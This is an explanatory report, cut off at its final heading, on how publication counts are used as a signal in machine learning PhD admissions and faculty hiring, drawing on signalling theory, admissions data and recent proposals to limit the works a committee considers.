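# Publication counts as a hiring signal and the cost of thin records in machine learning careers

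## Why do employers read a publication list as a sign of research ability?

Machine learning researchers study programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and they report their results in papers. Universities and companies look at these papers when they choose PhD students, professors and research staff. Often they look mainly at the publication count, which is the number of a person's papers that conferences or journals (usually a few named ones) have accepted, regardless of what the papers contain.

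Employers who read a publication list as a sign of research ability are using reasoning that economists worked out decades ago for diplomas and managers' careers. But a researcher who spent three years on a good idea that failed can have the same short list as one who did little in that time, and employers can't tell the two apart from the list alone.

### How machine learning publishes

In most sciences, researchers publish their important papers in journals. In much of computing, they publish them at conferences, as Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, written on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. Machine learning has journals, which review papers all year round, but they are secondary to its conferences. NeurIPS (2026) gave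 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting, while the previous year's main programme had more than 5,000 papers.

When people in machine learning speak of a "top venue", they chiefly mean one of three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, name these as the three most impactful conferences in AI, according to a Google Scholar ranking based on citations. The most recent figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), from ICLR (2026) and from ICML (2026).

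| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

About one submission in four is accepted, and the three conferences together accept some 17,000 papers per cycle. These percentages slightly overstate the difficulty. ICLR calculates its rate on all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers disqualified for breaking rules. It accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision. Submissions to ICLR also rose by two thirds in one year, from 11,603 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026).

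NeurIPS (2026) sets out the conference's review process in a handbook for authors and reviewers. In outline, authors submit up to nine pages of main text without their names on it. Several researchers review it, and authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, an arrangement called "double-blind" review. Each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives an overall score from 1 to 6, and states how confident they are. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends acceptance or rejection, which a more senior chair then checks. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) put the deadline at 6 May and the decisions at 24 September, so authors of a rejected paper wait four and a half months before they can send it to the next conference. Chance plays a part in whether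 a borderline paper is accepted.

Rejected NeurIPS papers stay private unless the authors choose to post them, so an employer who reads a CV sees the acceptances but cannot tell how many papers were submitted.

Many CVs also list workshop papers and preprints. Workshops are small specialist meetings attached to the big conferences. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 for its December meeting and lets each run its own call for papers. Many are "non-archival", so a paper shown there does not count as formally published and its authors may still submit it to a main conference. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, without review. Preprints let others read and cite the work months earlier, and some attract more citations than the reviewed version that follows, according to Amato and colleagues. But anyone can post one, so employers usually give preprints, like workshop papers,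 less weight than a main-conference acceptance.

Most machine learning papers have several authors. By convention, the first author did most of the work and the last is the senior researcher who supervised it, though some theory papers list names alphabetically. First authorship is therefore the closest thing on a CV to evidence that a particular person can carry a project from idea to result. The evidence is soft because authors settle the order among themselves, and NeurIPS lets them change it even after acceptance, as long as they don't add or remove anyone. A raw publication count ignores author order, which is a serious omission in a field where ICLR has capped each author at 20 submissions for its 2027 conference.

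### When a paper can sort people

An employer cannot see research ability in an interview, because it shows over years in the problems a person chooses and in what they do when an experiment fails. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays now and finds out later what it bought. The employer therefore has to judge applicants by what it can observe. Spence called an observable attribute a "signal" if applicants can acquire it by spending time, effort or money, as they can a degree, and distinguished it from attributes they cannot change, such as age. A publication count is a signal in this sense.

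The theory's central point is that a signal sorts people by ability only if abler people can acquire it with less time, strain or money. If it takes the same amount from everyone, all those who face the same rewards make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

Spence showed this with a small numerical example about education, which carries over directly to papers. Suppose half of all applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the other half are worth 2. Let *y* be the amount of work a person has published. Producing it costs the weaker researcher *y* and the abler one, who has better ideas and wastes fewer months, only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose *y* reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

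If the bar is 1.5, a weaker researcher who clears it earns 2 but puts in effort worth 1.5. The net gain of 0.5 is less than the 1 they would earn without publishing, so they don't publish. An abler researcher clears the bar with effort worth only 0.75 and nets 1.25, so publishing is worthwhile. Since only abler researchers publish, employers are correct to believe that published researchers are worth 2, and nobody has a reason to change course.

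The publication list separates the two types only when the bar, *y*, is between 1 and 2. The weaker researcher doesn't publish if 1 > 2 − *y*, and the abler one does if 2 − *y*/2 > 1. At a bar of 0.8, the weaker researcher would keep 1.2 by publishing, more than the 1 from not publishing, so both types publish. At 2.5, the abler researcher would keep only 0.75, so nobody publishes.

Any bar in that range sorts researchers equally well, so employers who raise it from 1.1 to 1.9 learn nothing more about anybody, while the able researcher's gain after costs falls from 1.45 to 1.05. Able researchers can even be worse off with the signal than without it. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, but with a bar of 1.5 the able researcher ends up with 1.25 after costs. An employer who used to ask for two papers and now asks for five may just be wasting applicants' time.

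Papers have one advantage over the education in Spence's example, which adds nothing to a person's productivity and isn't part of the job. A paper is a sample of the work the employer is hiring for. But papers still need to be easier to produce for more able researchers than for less able ones, and this can change. Anything that makes papers easy for everyone to produce, including AI writing tools, weakens that condition. Spence also noted that a signal may work for some jobs and fail for others, because how easy it is to acquire can depend on one kind of ability and not another. Publishing quickly may well be easier for people who run experiments fast, but it is much less clear that it is easier for people who pick the right problem.

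### Inferring ability from past output

In Spence's model, applicants know how good they are and try to prove it. A second theory, which economists call career concerns, fits the early years of a research career better. In Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability at the start, and everyone learns about it by watching output. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018), Heinsalu corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

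Each year's output in the model is the sum of ability, effort and luck. The employer subtracts the effort it expects from everyone and treats the rest as a noisy measurement of ability. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate after *n* years is a weighted average:

estimate = (*h* × *m* + *n* × *k* × average yearly output) / (*h* + *n* × *k*)

Here *m* is the employer's first guess, *h* is how firmly it holds that guess, and *k* is how reliable a single year's output is. Suppose the employer first guesses that a candidate's ability is worth one paper a year, with *h* = 1 and *k* = 1/4, so that luck matters a good deal. After one year without a paper, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8. After four such years it is 0.5, and a fifth lowers it only to 0.44. The first empty year lowers the estimate by nearly four times as much as the fifth, because the employer has so little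 other evidence at the start of a career.

In this theory, the employer assumes that everyone is striving for visible output, so a person who puts the effort elsewhere looks less able than they are. If someone spent those four years on a project that could not have produced a paper in that time, the years provide no information about their ability. An employer who knew this would leave the estimate at 1, but one who sees only the publication list lowers it to 0.5.

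### Why evaluators count

An employer could read a candidate's papers and judge them, and Amato and colleagues urge this, arguing that quality and influence should outweigh volume. They explain that this often doesn't happen because the field has become so broad, and its output so large, that some of a candidate's own peers can no longer critically evaluate the whole body of work and count papers instead.

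Three hundred applicants with four papers each make 1,200 papers. At an hour each, which is quick for nine dense pages, one reader would need thirty full working weeks to read them. Much of the reading would also be poor. The NeurIPS review form has a confidence level for reviewers who probably did not understand the central parts of a paper, even though the conference matches reviewers to papers by subject. Hiring managers get no such matching, so one who works on speech recognition may have to judge a proof about optimisation.

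Employers who count acceptances at top venues rely on reviewers who have read the papers instead of reading them themselves. The count also lets a hiring committee compare candidates in different fields, such as one who trains robots and one who proves theorems, even if its members cannot agree on whose ideas are deeper. Amato and colleagues, however, call the venue a "useful, but not definitive" guide, since weak papers get into strong conferences and strong papers end up in weak ones. They add that counting may have encouraged trivial papers and rings of reviewers who approve each other's work.

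### Alignment research

The convention fits AI alignment less well than some other fields. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems do not. They work in safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and university groups. Some work alone on grants from philanthropic funders. Many come from physics, mathematics or software engineering with no machine learning papers.

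A common way into alignment research is a fellowship, a funded programme in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor for some months. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program are well-known examples. The mentor can watch the newcomer work during that time, an opportunity that a distant employer lacks.

Much alignment work is empirical. A team might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and test whether other researchers can uncover it. Such a project yields measurements and code, and it fits in a nine-page paper. Conceptual research uses argument, definition or mathematics instead of experiments on models. Someone might try to define what it would mean for a system to accept being switched off, and ask whether any training method could produce that disposition. The result may be an essay on a public forum, or the researcher may discover after a year that the definition is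 incoherent.

### What a thin record can mean

A thin record is a publication list with few or no papers for the years worked. Employers are right to consider low ability as a possible reason, but there are at least five others.

The project may have failed. Projects with a low chance of success but a large result if they succeed usually end with nothing to announce. They may leave a null result, a finding that a method did not work or that an expected effect was absent. NeurIPS invites papers on negative results and on high-risk ideas with only preliminary evidence, but it warns that the bar for both is high, a warning it does not give for ordinary submissions.

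The work may have been conceptual, or just unfashionable. The same handbook tells area chairs that reviewers often do not treat unfashionable subjects fairly.

Research may stay private because company researchers often cannot publish what they find. Miserocchi and colleagues compared computer scientists who moved to one of six large technology firms with others who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the publications of those at the firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the university group. The output of those who joined firms had been climbing steeply before they moved, so a sudden loss of talent is not a plausible explanation.

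The field may be slow. A long proof or an experiment on physical robots can take years, while a test on an existing model takes weeks, and researchers in subfields that publish in journals may wait longer for reviews.

A thin record may also mean that the person started late. A newcomer from physics has had less time to publish in machine learning, and conferences' efforts to control the number of submissions can add to the delay. ICLR's 2027 rules allow each person to submit only one paper on which no author has previously had work accepted at a major machine learning conference or journal. The limit does not apply to papers that a newcomer writes with an established co-author.

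All these people send in the same short list. Suppose that, of a hundred applicants with empty lists, sixty are worth 1 to the employer and forty are worth 2, as in Spence's example. An employer who cannot tell them apart should value each at the average, 1.4, which overvalues the sixty and undervalues the forty. The forty could set themselves apart with legible output, meaning work that an outsider can find and assess quickly, such as a paper, a codebase or a public write-up. Whether they have any can depend on why their record is thin. A failed experiment can leave behind a well-documented codebase, but three years of confidential work may leave nothing that an outsider is allowed to see.

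If enough applicants with long lists are available, the employer need not settle on 1.4 and can pass over the whole hundred. Spence observed that employers correct their beliefs by watching how the people they hired turn out, but if some kinds of applicant never enter a market, employers get no data about them, and a mistaken belief can last indefinitely. He was thinking of people who rationally decide not to apply. A rule that discards every application without a top-venue paper has the same effect, since an employer who never hires these applicants cannot find out how many of them were good.

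## How much do papers matter for getting into a machine learning PhD?

MIT, Stanford and the University of Washington do not list a published paper as a requirement for PhD applicants. They look for signs that an applicant can do research, such as a paper. Papers very probably help, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Letters from researchers who have worked with the applicant seem to matter at least as much as papers.

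### How a department reads an application

Applicants to a computing PhD in the United States submit their university grades, a statement of purpose and letters of recommendation, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The statement covers their past research and what they want to work on next. In many departments individual professors choose their own students, so admission also depends on whether a professor in the applicant's area can fund a new student.

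*How Applications are Evaluated*, a guide based on admissions at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes how a committee first assesses applications and passes promising ones to professors in the relevant area. At Michigan, each professor scores the academic record, letters, experience and essays from 1 to 6, then adds an overall score and written comments. Papers have no separate score. Professors usually start from a summary screen and may never open the full application if the summary does not appeal to them.

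Professors choosing between finalists often describe each one in a single sentence. The guide's example compares an applicant who has published a study with one who has taught a lot but never submitted any research. A paper is easy to mention in one sentence, but two years spent on an idea that failed take longer to explain, and the applicant or a recommender has to do that in the statement or a letter.

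Word of mouth can get an applicant past the committee, since a professor who hears from a friend that a student is excellent will probably look up the application directly. Poor grades, on the other hand, may leave an application with so few readers at some selective universities that nobody notices several papers listed further down.

The University of Washington's computer science school made offers to 5% to 7% of its applicants in 2023. Its published figures vary, from 2,650 to more than 3,000 applicants and from 150 to 179 offers. According to the National Academies, 175 PhD students and postdocs read the applications first. Groups of professors in about 15 research areas then read the remaining ones, and an applicant could go forward only if a professor had interviewed them and was willing to argue for them.

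Departments and professors give different advice about contacting a potential supervisor before admission. The University of Washington's *Ph.D. Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants don't need to. Professors in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science won't discuss supervision with anyone who has not yet been admitted. But the Graph and Geometric Learning Lab tells applicants that asking early about working together can be a very effective way to stand out. Working together also gives the professor something to write about in a recommendation letter, which an introductory email does not.

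### What departments and supervisors ask for

On its *PhD Admissions* page, Stanford asks applicants to list all their publications but sets no minimum. MIT EECS discourages applicants from sending papers because it receives too many applications, though they may provide links. Its committee wants to know whether an applicant can do independent research, and gives no weight to letters that only vouch for character. Washington also looks for research potential, supported by letters, and considers whether the applicant had access to research. The National Academies want departments to look at research experience "beyond publications", arguing that papers don't always indicate potential.

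Individual supervisors are often more explicit. One professor at the University of Toronto judges applicants on mathematics and programming, as shown by grades, competition awards and papers at top venues. The Graph and Geometric Learning Lab also encourages papers at top venues but doesn't consider the number crucial. It prefers an applicant who led one strong paper from the idea to the writing over one who played small parts in many.

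Advice from applicants gives papers more weight than the departments' own pages do, though it doesn't always rank them first. Tim Dettmers, who got into Stanford, Washington and Carnegie Mellon, wrote a widely used guide in 2018 that assumed its readers probably had at least one paper already. He ranked recommendations above research experience, which he said committees measure by publications, first authorship and the prestige of the conference. He explained that a student who has already published at NeurIPS can probably start on another NeurIPS paper straight away, while one who hasn't may need a year of training, which is stressful for both student and supervisor. He thought unusual creativity counted for little, because a committee could attribute a single creative paper to luck.

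Dettmers was already complaining of "publication inflation", meaning that each paper was worth less as more applicants had one. The advice has changed little since. codetalker7 (2025), in *Grad School Admissions*, tells readers to build a research profile and try for good first-author papers. But applicants to these PhDs at MIT, Stanford and Washington can no longer support their case with the GRE, a standardised graduate admissions test that Dettmers described as a filter. The test was weak evidence of research ability, but a student could do well on it without access to a lab.

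### What the admissions data can tell us

Dettmers also published estimates of the chance of getting into one leading programme. Everyone in the table had personal connections and at least one strong letter, and those in the last row had at least two.

| Undergraduate university | Papers | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1 to 3 | 38% |
| Top 4 | 1 to 3 | 14% |
| Top 20 | 2 to 4 | 21% |
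| Below top 20, best in its country | 2 to 4 | 11% |
| Below top 20, not best in its country | More than 4 | 5% |

He had figures for universities and papers, but his evidence about letters and connections came from conversations with admitted students. Because every group in the table has at least one paper, the table doesn't show how much a first paper helps.

The closest thing to a study of real admissions decisions is *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017), which trained a program on three years of applications to predict the decisions of the head of graduate admissions. The general features it lists are grades, test scores, research area, previous degrees and universities attended, but not papers. The program also used the length and wording of recommendation letters. It was right for 77.8% of PhD applicants, but rejecting everyone would have been right for about 74%, since the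 other reported figures imply that only about 26% of the applicants in the test were admitted. The program identified only 40% of those admitted, so much of what decided these cases was probably information it didn't have or couldn't interpret.

No one seems to have estimated the causal effect of a paper on an applicant's chances of admission, and doing so would be hard. An applicant with a paper usually also has a professor who supervised the work and can write a detailed letter about it, and is more likely to attend a university with active machine learning labs. A simple comparison of applicants with and without papers would attribute the effects of these advantages to the paper. A better study would need departments' records on the people they rejected, and would compare applicants whose papers barely got into a conference with those whose papers barely missed. Evidence that an accepted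 paper helps students get jobs later would not settle the question, because employers and admissions committees have different information.

### Prior university

The evidence on where students come from is better. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2023) looked at students and their advisors at 25 leading North American universities. Its data came from an earlier paper, *Diversity dilemmas* (2023), which found signs of bias by nationality but not by gender.

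Kalhor and Bahrak ranked the 30 universities that had sent the most students and compared the result with the 2022 QS ranking for computer science. The two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.42, which means that in about 71% of pairs, the university with the better QS rank had sent more students. They call this relatively strong and conclude that prior university is a significant factor in admission. Their data don't fully support that conclusion because they had no information on rejected applicants. A university could rank high on the list because it is large or because many of its students apply.

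They also found that 2.9% of students had attended the same undergraduate university as their advisor, compared with 0.9% under random matching. If the dataset has 9,400 student-advisor pairs, as their simulation does, that is about 270 pairs instead of about 80. They attribute this to favouritism, which could explain some of it. But students may also seek out professors who went to their undergraduate university, or stay there for a PhD with a professor who also studied there. Even if favouritism explained all the extra pairs, they would be only 2% of the total.

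Dettmers's estimates suggest that papers only partly make up for a less famous university. An applicant from a lesser-known university had a 5% chance of admission with more than four papers, while one from a top-two university had a 38% chance with one to three. Kalhor and Bahrak can't address this question because they have no data on students' papers.

Counting papers may well add to the advantage of students at famous universities, who can easily join a lab that publishes at NeurIPS when most students elsewhere can't. The National Academies make the same point about research experience in general, and say that selecting on it works against first-generation students and those at universities that rarely send anyone to a PhD. Washington tries to correct for this with a separate review for people who had little access to research or took an unusual route. For autumn 2023 it marked 321 applications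 for this review, and professors read 129 of them. About 21 of the 321 (6.5%) led to admission, almost the same rate as for all applicants.

### Europe and the master's degree

American PhD students usually earn a master's degree after about two years and finish the PhD in about six, according to the *Computer Science Graduate School Application Guide*. In much of Europe, students finish a master's degree before starting a PhD. By the time they apply, they have usually written a thesis and had another year or two to produce a paper.

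A supervisor could expect more papers from an applicant who has had more time, or could read the applicant's thesis and worry less about papers. Academic Positions' *Do You Need Publications to Apply for a PhD Program?* says that papers are not required, but this is a job board's advice for all subjects, and European machine learning groups may be stricter.

A master's degree may do little by itself to help people who then apply to PhD programmes in the United States. Dettmers put the chance of admission at 5% for someone with a master's from a top-three university, one to four papers, a strong letter and connections. He extended his own master's by a year to do research internships, and believed he would not have got into the leading programmes otherwise.

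### Paying for co-authorship

Students without a lab nearby can now pay for research experience. Companies sell programmes in which school and college students work on a paper with a mentor, and the market has grown quickly. Polygence says that when it started in 2019, few school students did academic research and only a handful of selective journals published their work. By 2026 it described research as a popular activity for school students.

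Algoverse, the best-known case in machine learning, announced in October 2025 that NeurIPS had accepted 60 unique papers by 230 of its students, up from 7 papers the year before (Algoverse, 2025). It called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field. But all the papers it lists appear under the names of workshops or workshop topics, such as "Mechanistic Interpretability" and "AI for Health", so they are probably all workshop papers, which carry less weight than main-conference papers. The list has 63 entries, but nine papers appear twice, which leaves 54 different titles.

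A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *If one program gives off feelings*, wrote that students pay about $3,000 for a 70% chance of co-authoring a NeurIPS workshop paper. If that is right, students pay about $4,300 on average for each co-authorship, though this is one person's account.

Most of the public criticism has been about volume. According to NextShark's *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers*, Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed authorship of 113 papers in one year, 89 of which were accepted at a leading AI conference that December. Many of the co-authors were his students, most of whom are in high school. Futurism reported that Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, objected that he could not even read 100 technical papers carefully in a year. Algoverse attributes its growth to deeper mentorship, tighter processes and higher standards.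 It also says that the previous year's authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, but doesn't say how many did, or whether they would have got in anyway.

Spence's condition requires publishing to be easier for abler people, and these programmes reduce that difference. In the earlier example, a weaker researcher had to put in effort worth 1.5 to gain 1. Suppose a programme supplies the idea and most of the guidance, which cuts the student's effort to 0.5, and charges a fee worth 0.3. The weaker researcher now gives up 0.8 in effort and money to gain 1, and so publishes. An able student who can't afford the fee looks worse by comparison.

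Some of the students surely learn a lot, and several of Algoverse's papers earned "spotlight" status. A machine learning professor can check whether a paper was in the main conference and who the first author was, and can read the recommendation letters. An undergraduate admissions officer is less likely to know the difference between NeurIPS and a NeurIPS workshop. Since most of Algoverse's students are still at school, it may affect PhD admissions mainly through which undergraduate universities they get into.

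More papers do not create more PhD places. On the University of Toronto's *How to join my research group* page, the professor David Duvenaud tells applicants that their chances are probably not good, because there are too few machine learning professors. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) uses a mathematical model of research assistants competing for PhD places to show that when AI makes everyone more productive and the number of places stays fixed, each strong application has a lower chance of success. Paid programmes that add papers have the same effect. If the number of applicants with a paper rises from 100 to 500 and there are still only 50 places, the share who must miss out rises from at least half to at least nine in ten. A professor choosing among the 500 has to ask for something more, and a student who would once have got in with a single workshop paper may need another year of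 work.

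## How much do papers matter for becoming a professor?

Papers matter most at the start of a faculty search, when a department cuts several hundred applications to a few dozen interviews. At the interview, candidates' talks and meetings with the department matter more. Among computer scientists who became professors, the rank of their PhD department predicted where they were hired better than the number of papers they had written.

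### From several hundred applications to one offer

Applicants for a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) send a CV with a publication list, research and teaching statements, and letters of recommendation. Most departments start processing applications by late December, according to Unnat's *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search*. An applicant can therefore list a paper that NeurIPS accepts in late September, but a rejected paper will probably still be a preprint when the committee starts reading.

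Most applicants for faculty jobs are rejected before the interview stage. In 2023–24, the University of Michigan's computer science division received 591 applications for faculty positions, 562 of them tenure-track, and invited 38 people to interview, according to CS Guides' *Miscellaneous*.

Welsh (2012), in *How to get a faculty job, Part 1*, wrote that a strong publication record does the most to make an application stand out, followed by strong letters. He thought research and teaching statements mattered much less, and warned that even a brilliant research statement can't make up for a weak publication record. This hurts applicants whose projects failed, because the research statement is where they would explain what happened.

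A recommendation letter could explain a thin publication record, but committees have learned to discount praise. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist and former department chair Lance Fortnow explains that computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to infer what the writer really thinks. He adds that many letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes the writer's opinion harder to infer.

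Candidates who reach the interview have much better odds. Welsh, who served on Harvard's hiring committee in 2008, recalled in *How to get a faculty job, Part 1b* that the committee held about a dozen interviews for several openings and hired three people. *How to get a faculty job, Part 2* describes the visit as one or two long days with a job talk (a lecture on the candidate's research), meetings with professors, deans and students, and usually a dinner. Welsh considered the interview far more important than the written application.

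A publication count probably matters most in the first cut of applicants. Nearly everyone who gets an interview at a leading department has a strong list, so the list is less useful for choosing among them, and professors can now ask candidates about the work directly. They also consider what the department needs. Rusinkiewicz told The Daily Princetonian that Princeton considers how far a candidate would complement and broaden the existing faculty.

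These are insiders' recollections, mostly of research universities, and teaching colleges can differ. Rebelsky writes in *Assessing Candidates* that a strong set of statements is generally enough to get a computer science application a second read at Grinnell College.

### What hiring records show

The most detailed study of the results of these searches is *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* by Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016). They started with a list of all 5,032 regular faculty at the 205 computing departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs. They kept the 2,659 who earned their PhD at these institutions and started their first assistant professorship at one of them in a known year between 1970 and 2011.

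Researchers ranked departments by how well each placed its graduates at other prestigious departments. Only 12% of the professors got their first job at a department ranked above the one that trained them. That number is low partly because the researchers chose the ranking to have as few such moves as possible.

Way and colleagues measured productivity by counting each person's journal, conference and workshop papers up to one year after they started the job, ignoring venue and author order. Because researchers publish faster in some subfields than in others, the team used the words in paper titles to identify each person's subfields, then compared the person's count with the norm in those subfields.

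Their model replays the job market one year at a time. It takes the people who found jobs that year and the jobs they filled, and fills the jobs one by one, with prestigious departments likely to choose early. For each job it draws a candidate at random, with odds that depend on this formula:

odds of a match ∝ 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*·*w*))

Here *x* is a list of facts about the candidate and the job, such as the candidate's productivity and the gap in rank between the two departments, and *w* is the weight on each fact. Way and colleagues adjusted the weights until the simulated jobs were as close in rank as possible to the jobs people actually got.

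They then added the facts one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the model's accuracy. The gap in rank between the PhD department and the hiring department came first, followed by productivity and then the hiring department's own rank. Doing a postdoc, a temporary research job after the PhD, made no significant difference by itself, and neither did staying in the same region, though the two together helped slightly. Gender, which they added last, made no significant difference.

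People who had done a postdoc had more papers, and once the model included papers, the postdoc added little. Its main benefit may therefore be the extra time to publish. But people with postdocs were more likely than others to get a better job than the model predicted, so the model may understate the benefit.

The model certainly misses some personal connections. About 6.6% of the professors got their first job at the university where they did their PhD, while the model predicted about 2%.

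The biggest limitation is that everyone in the data got a job, so the model can help explain why a person ended up at one department instead of another, but not why other people never became professors. If papers mainly decide who gets an interview, as Welsh's account suggests, much of their effect is on people missing from the data. Papers probably matter more for becoming a professor at all than their second place in this model implies.

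The rank of the PhD department is also hard to interpret, because prestigious departments may admit abler students, give them more help, or have professors whose recommendations hiring committees trust. And the data end in 2011, before machine learning conferences grew to their present size. In newer data, Miserocchi and colleagues found that AI papers predict academic jobs less well than papers in other areas of computing. But they also found that having a paper accepted at ICLR made female students more likely to get a tenure-track job.

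### Ten papers

No one seems to have published a count of how many papers new machine learning professors had when they were hired. The figure of ten comes from *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, where Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) remark that it "take[s] 10 good papers" for a new PhD to get a good academic interview. They put the phrase in quotation marks and give no data for it. Their subject is software engineering, so the number is at best common wisdom from a neighbouring field.

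Way and colleagues estimated that a woman needed about one more paper than an otherwise equivalent man to get the same job, which they described as an increase of roughly 10%. This suggests that a typical new professor had about ten papers one year into the job. But that count includes workshop papers and covers four decades of hiring, so it doesn't show how many papers at top venues a candidate needs today.

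The number of papers researchers have published by the time they are hired has risen quickly in at least one other science. *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* cites a finding that evolutionary biologists who became junior researchers in 2013 had published about 22 articles, compared with 12.5 in 2005. The same may have happened in machine learning, where conferences now accept thousands more papers, but a biology figure can't show by how much. Even a good count for computing as a whole would be a poor guide to machine learning, because a paper takes much more work in some areas of computing than in others.

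Very long publication lists are common among established researchers. Shaw and colleagues cite a survey of software engineering researchers in which more than 18% had written or co-written over 20 papers in the previous three years. A committee member who publishes at that rate may not find ten papers impressive.

### What the Computing Research Association recommends

The Computing Research Association set up a working group on hiring, promotion and tenure in 2024 and published the group's guidance in September 2025. In the guidance, Amato and colleagues favor quality over volume but concede that counting publications has become more common. They warn that a person can build a seemingly impressive record from dubious or fraudulent items.

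They want committees to look beyond the number of formally published papers to what a person has added to the field. The contribution can be a working system, an experimental finding, a better method, or a theoretical insight or framework. Conceptual research could count as a theoretical contribution, and a well-documented null result could plausibly count as an experimental finding. For software, they suggest considering downloads and users but want experts to make the final judgement, because a popular program may contain no important new idea.

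Departments don't have to follow this advice. According to Shaw and colleagues, the association had already called for evaluations based on three to five papers, but this did not work on its own. They blame a loop in which universities rank higher when their professors publish in selective venues, so they reward professors who do. Researchers then submit more papers, which leaves everyone with more reviewing to do and less time to read a candidate's work, so committees count papers instead. A department that stops counting won't change the rankings or the funders, and its own PhD students will still apply to departments that count.

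Candidates have also had more time to add to their lists. Amato and colleagues cite the association's annual Taulbee Survey for the backgrounds of new assistant professors:

| Year | Had completed a postdoc | Came straight from a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15% | 38% |
| 2024 | 33% | 30% |

They attribute the change partly to tight budgets, which limited faculty jobs, and to programmes that created postdoc positions in the meantime. A student who applies straight from a PhD now competes with more people who have had extra years to publish.

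A postdoc can be a second chance to build a record for someone whose PhD project failed, if they can persuade someone to hire them. Charles Day reported on research by Bedoor AlShebli, Petter Holme and colleagues, who found that the quantity and quality of a person's postdoc papers strongly predict whether they stay in academia. The study wasn't specific to machine learning, and some of the link may exist because people who want to stay try harder to publish.

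In his autumn 2026 jobs post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow expected the strongest theory students to find good positions but the next tier to struggle more than in the past, because many universities had cut or frozen hiring. Departments with money were still advertising, often for several positions at once.

### Committees that read only three papers

Some employers and funders have tried to stop evaluators from counting papers by limiting what they consider. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes a format used in Europe, in which every applicant attaches three papers of their choice to a CV and a research statement. The committee reads the papers to judge past work and the statement to judge what the applicant might do next. It uses the full publication list only to check that the applicant has enough experience to carry out those plans.

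Many of these institutions have signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Signatories agree not to use journal-based measures, such as a journal's average number of citations, in place of judging a researcher's individual papers. Huiberts reads the commitment as also ruling out paper counts and conference rankings. Someone on each of Huiberts's hiring committees still used them, but was quickly embarrassed into silence when reminded that the institution had signed DORA.

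Some funders also limit how many publications they consider. According to Huiberts, the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) judge an applicant's track record on the few publications they let the applicant attach. The European Research Council (ERC) considers up to ten. The United Kingdom applies the same principle in its national evaluation of universities.

The format is less common than this might suggest. All of Huiberts's own committees used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Committees may also ask for papers without reading them. When Fortnow was a department chair, he had faculty candidates upload a single paper, and he isn't sure it was always read.

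A funder can enforce a limit on the number of papers by refusing to accept more, but a hiring committee that asks for three papers and a full CV has to trust its members to ignore the other papers listed on the CV.

### Three works from July 2026 onwards

AI tools that can prove theorems and write papers have made the problem urgent in theoretical computer science. A working group at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley published a report, *AI and TCS: The next six months*, on 28 September 2026. According to Pal and Park's *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), the group proposed reviewing at most three works per applicant and recommended "chalk talks", in which candidates explain their work at a blackboard.

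Fortnow quotes a more detailed statement on hiring, which he attributes to a group of theory faculty responding to that report. Under its proposal, departments would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier works. They would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, through a chalk talk, a more mathematical interview or some other method.

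The cut-off date changes who benefits. The table shows four imaginary applicants and how many works a department would consider under the statement.

| Applicant | Works before July 2026 | Works since | Works considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, publishes a lot | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| New, publishes a lot | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| New, publishes slowly | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Project failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow newcomer catches up with the fast one but is still far behind the established applicant. The cutoff date makes sense if the aim is to discount papers that AI made easy to write, since older papers took more human work. It does little at first to discourage counting papers in general. Over time, the limit will apply to more of each candidate's record, and it will cover everything written by students who are only now starting a PhD.

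### Whom the limits help

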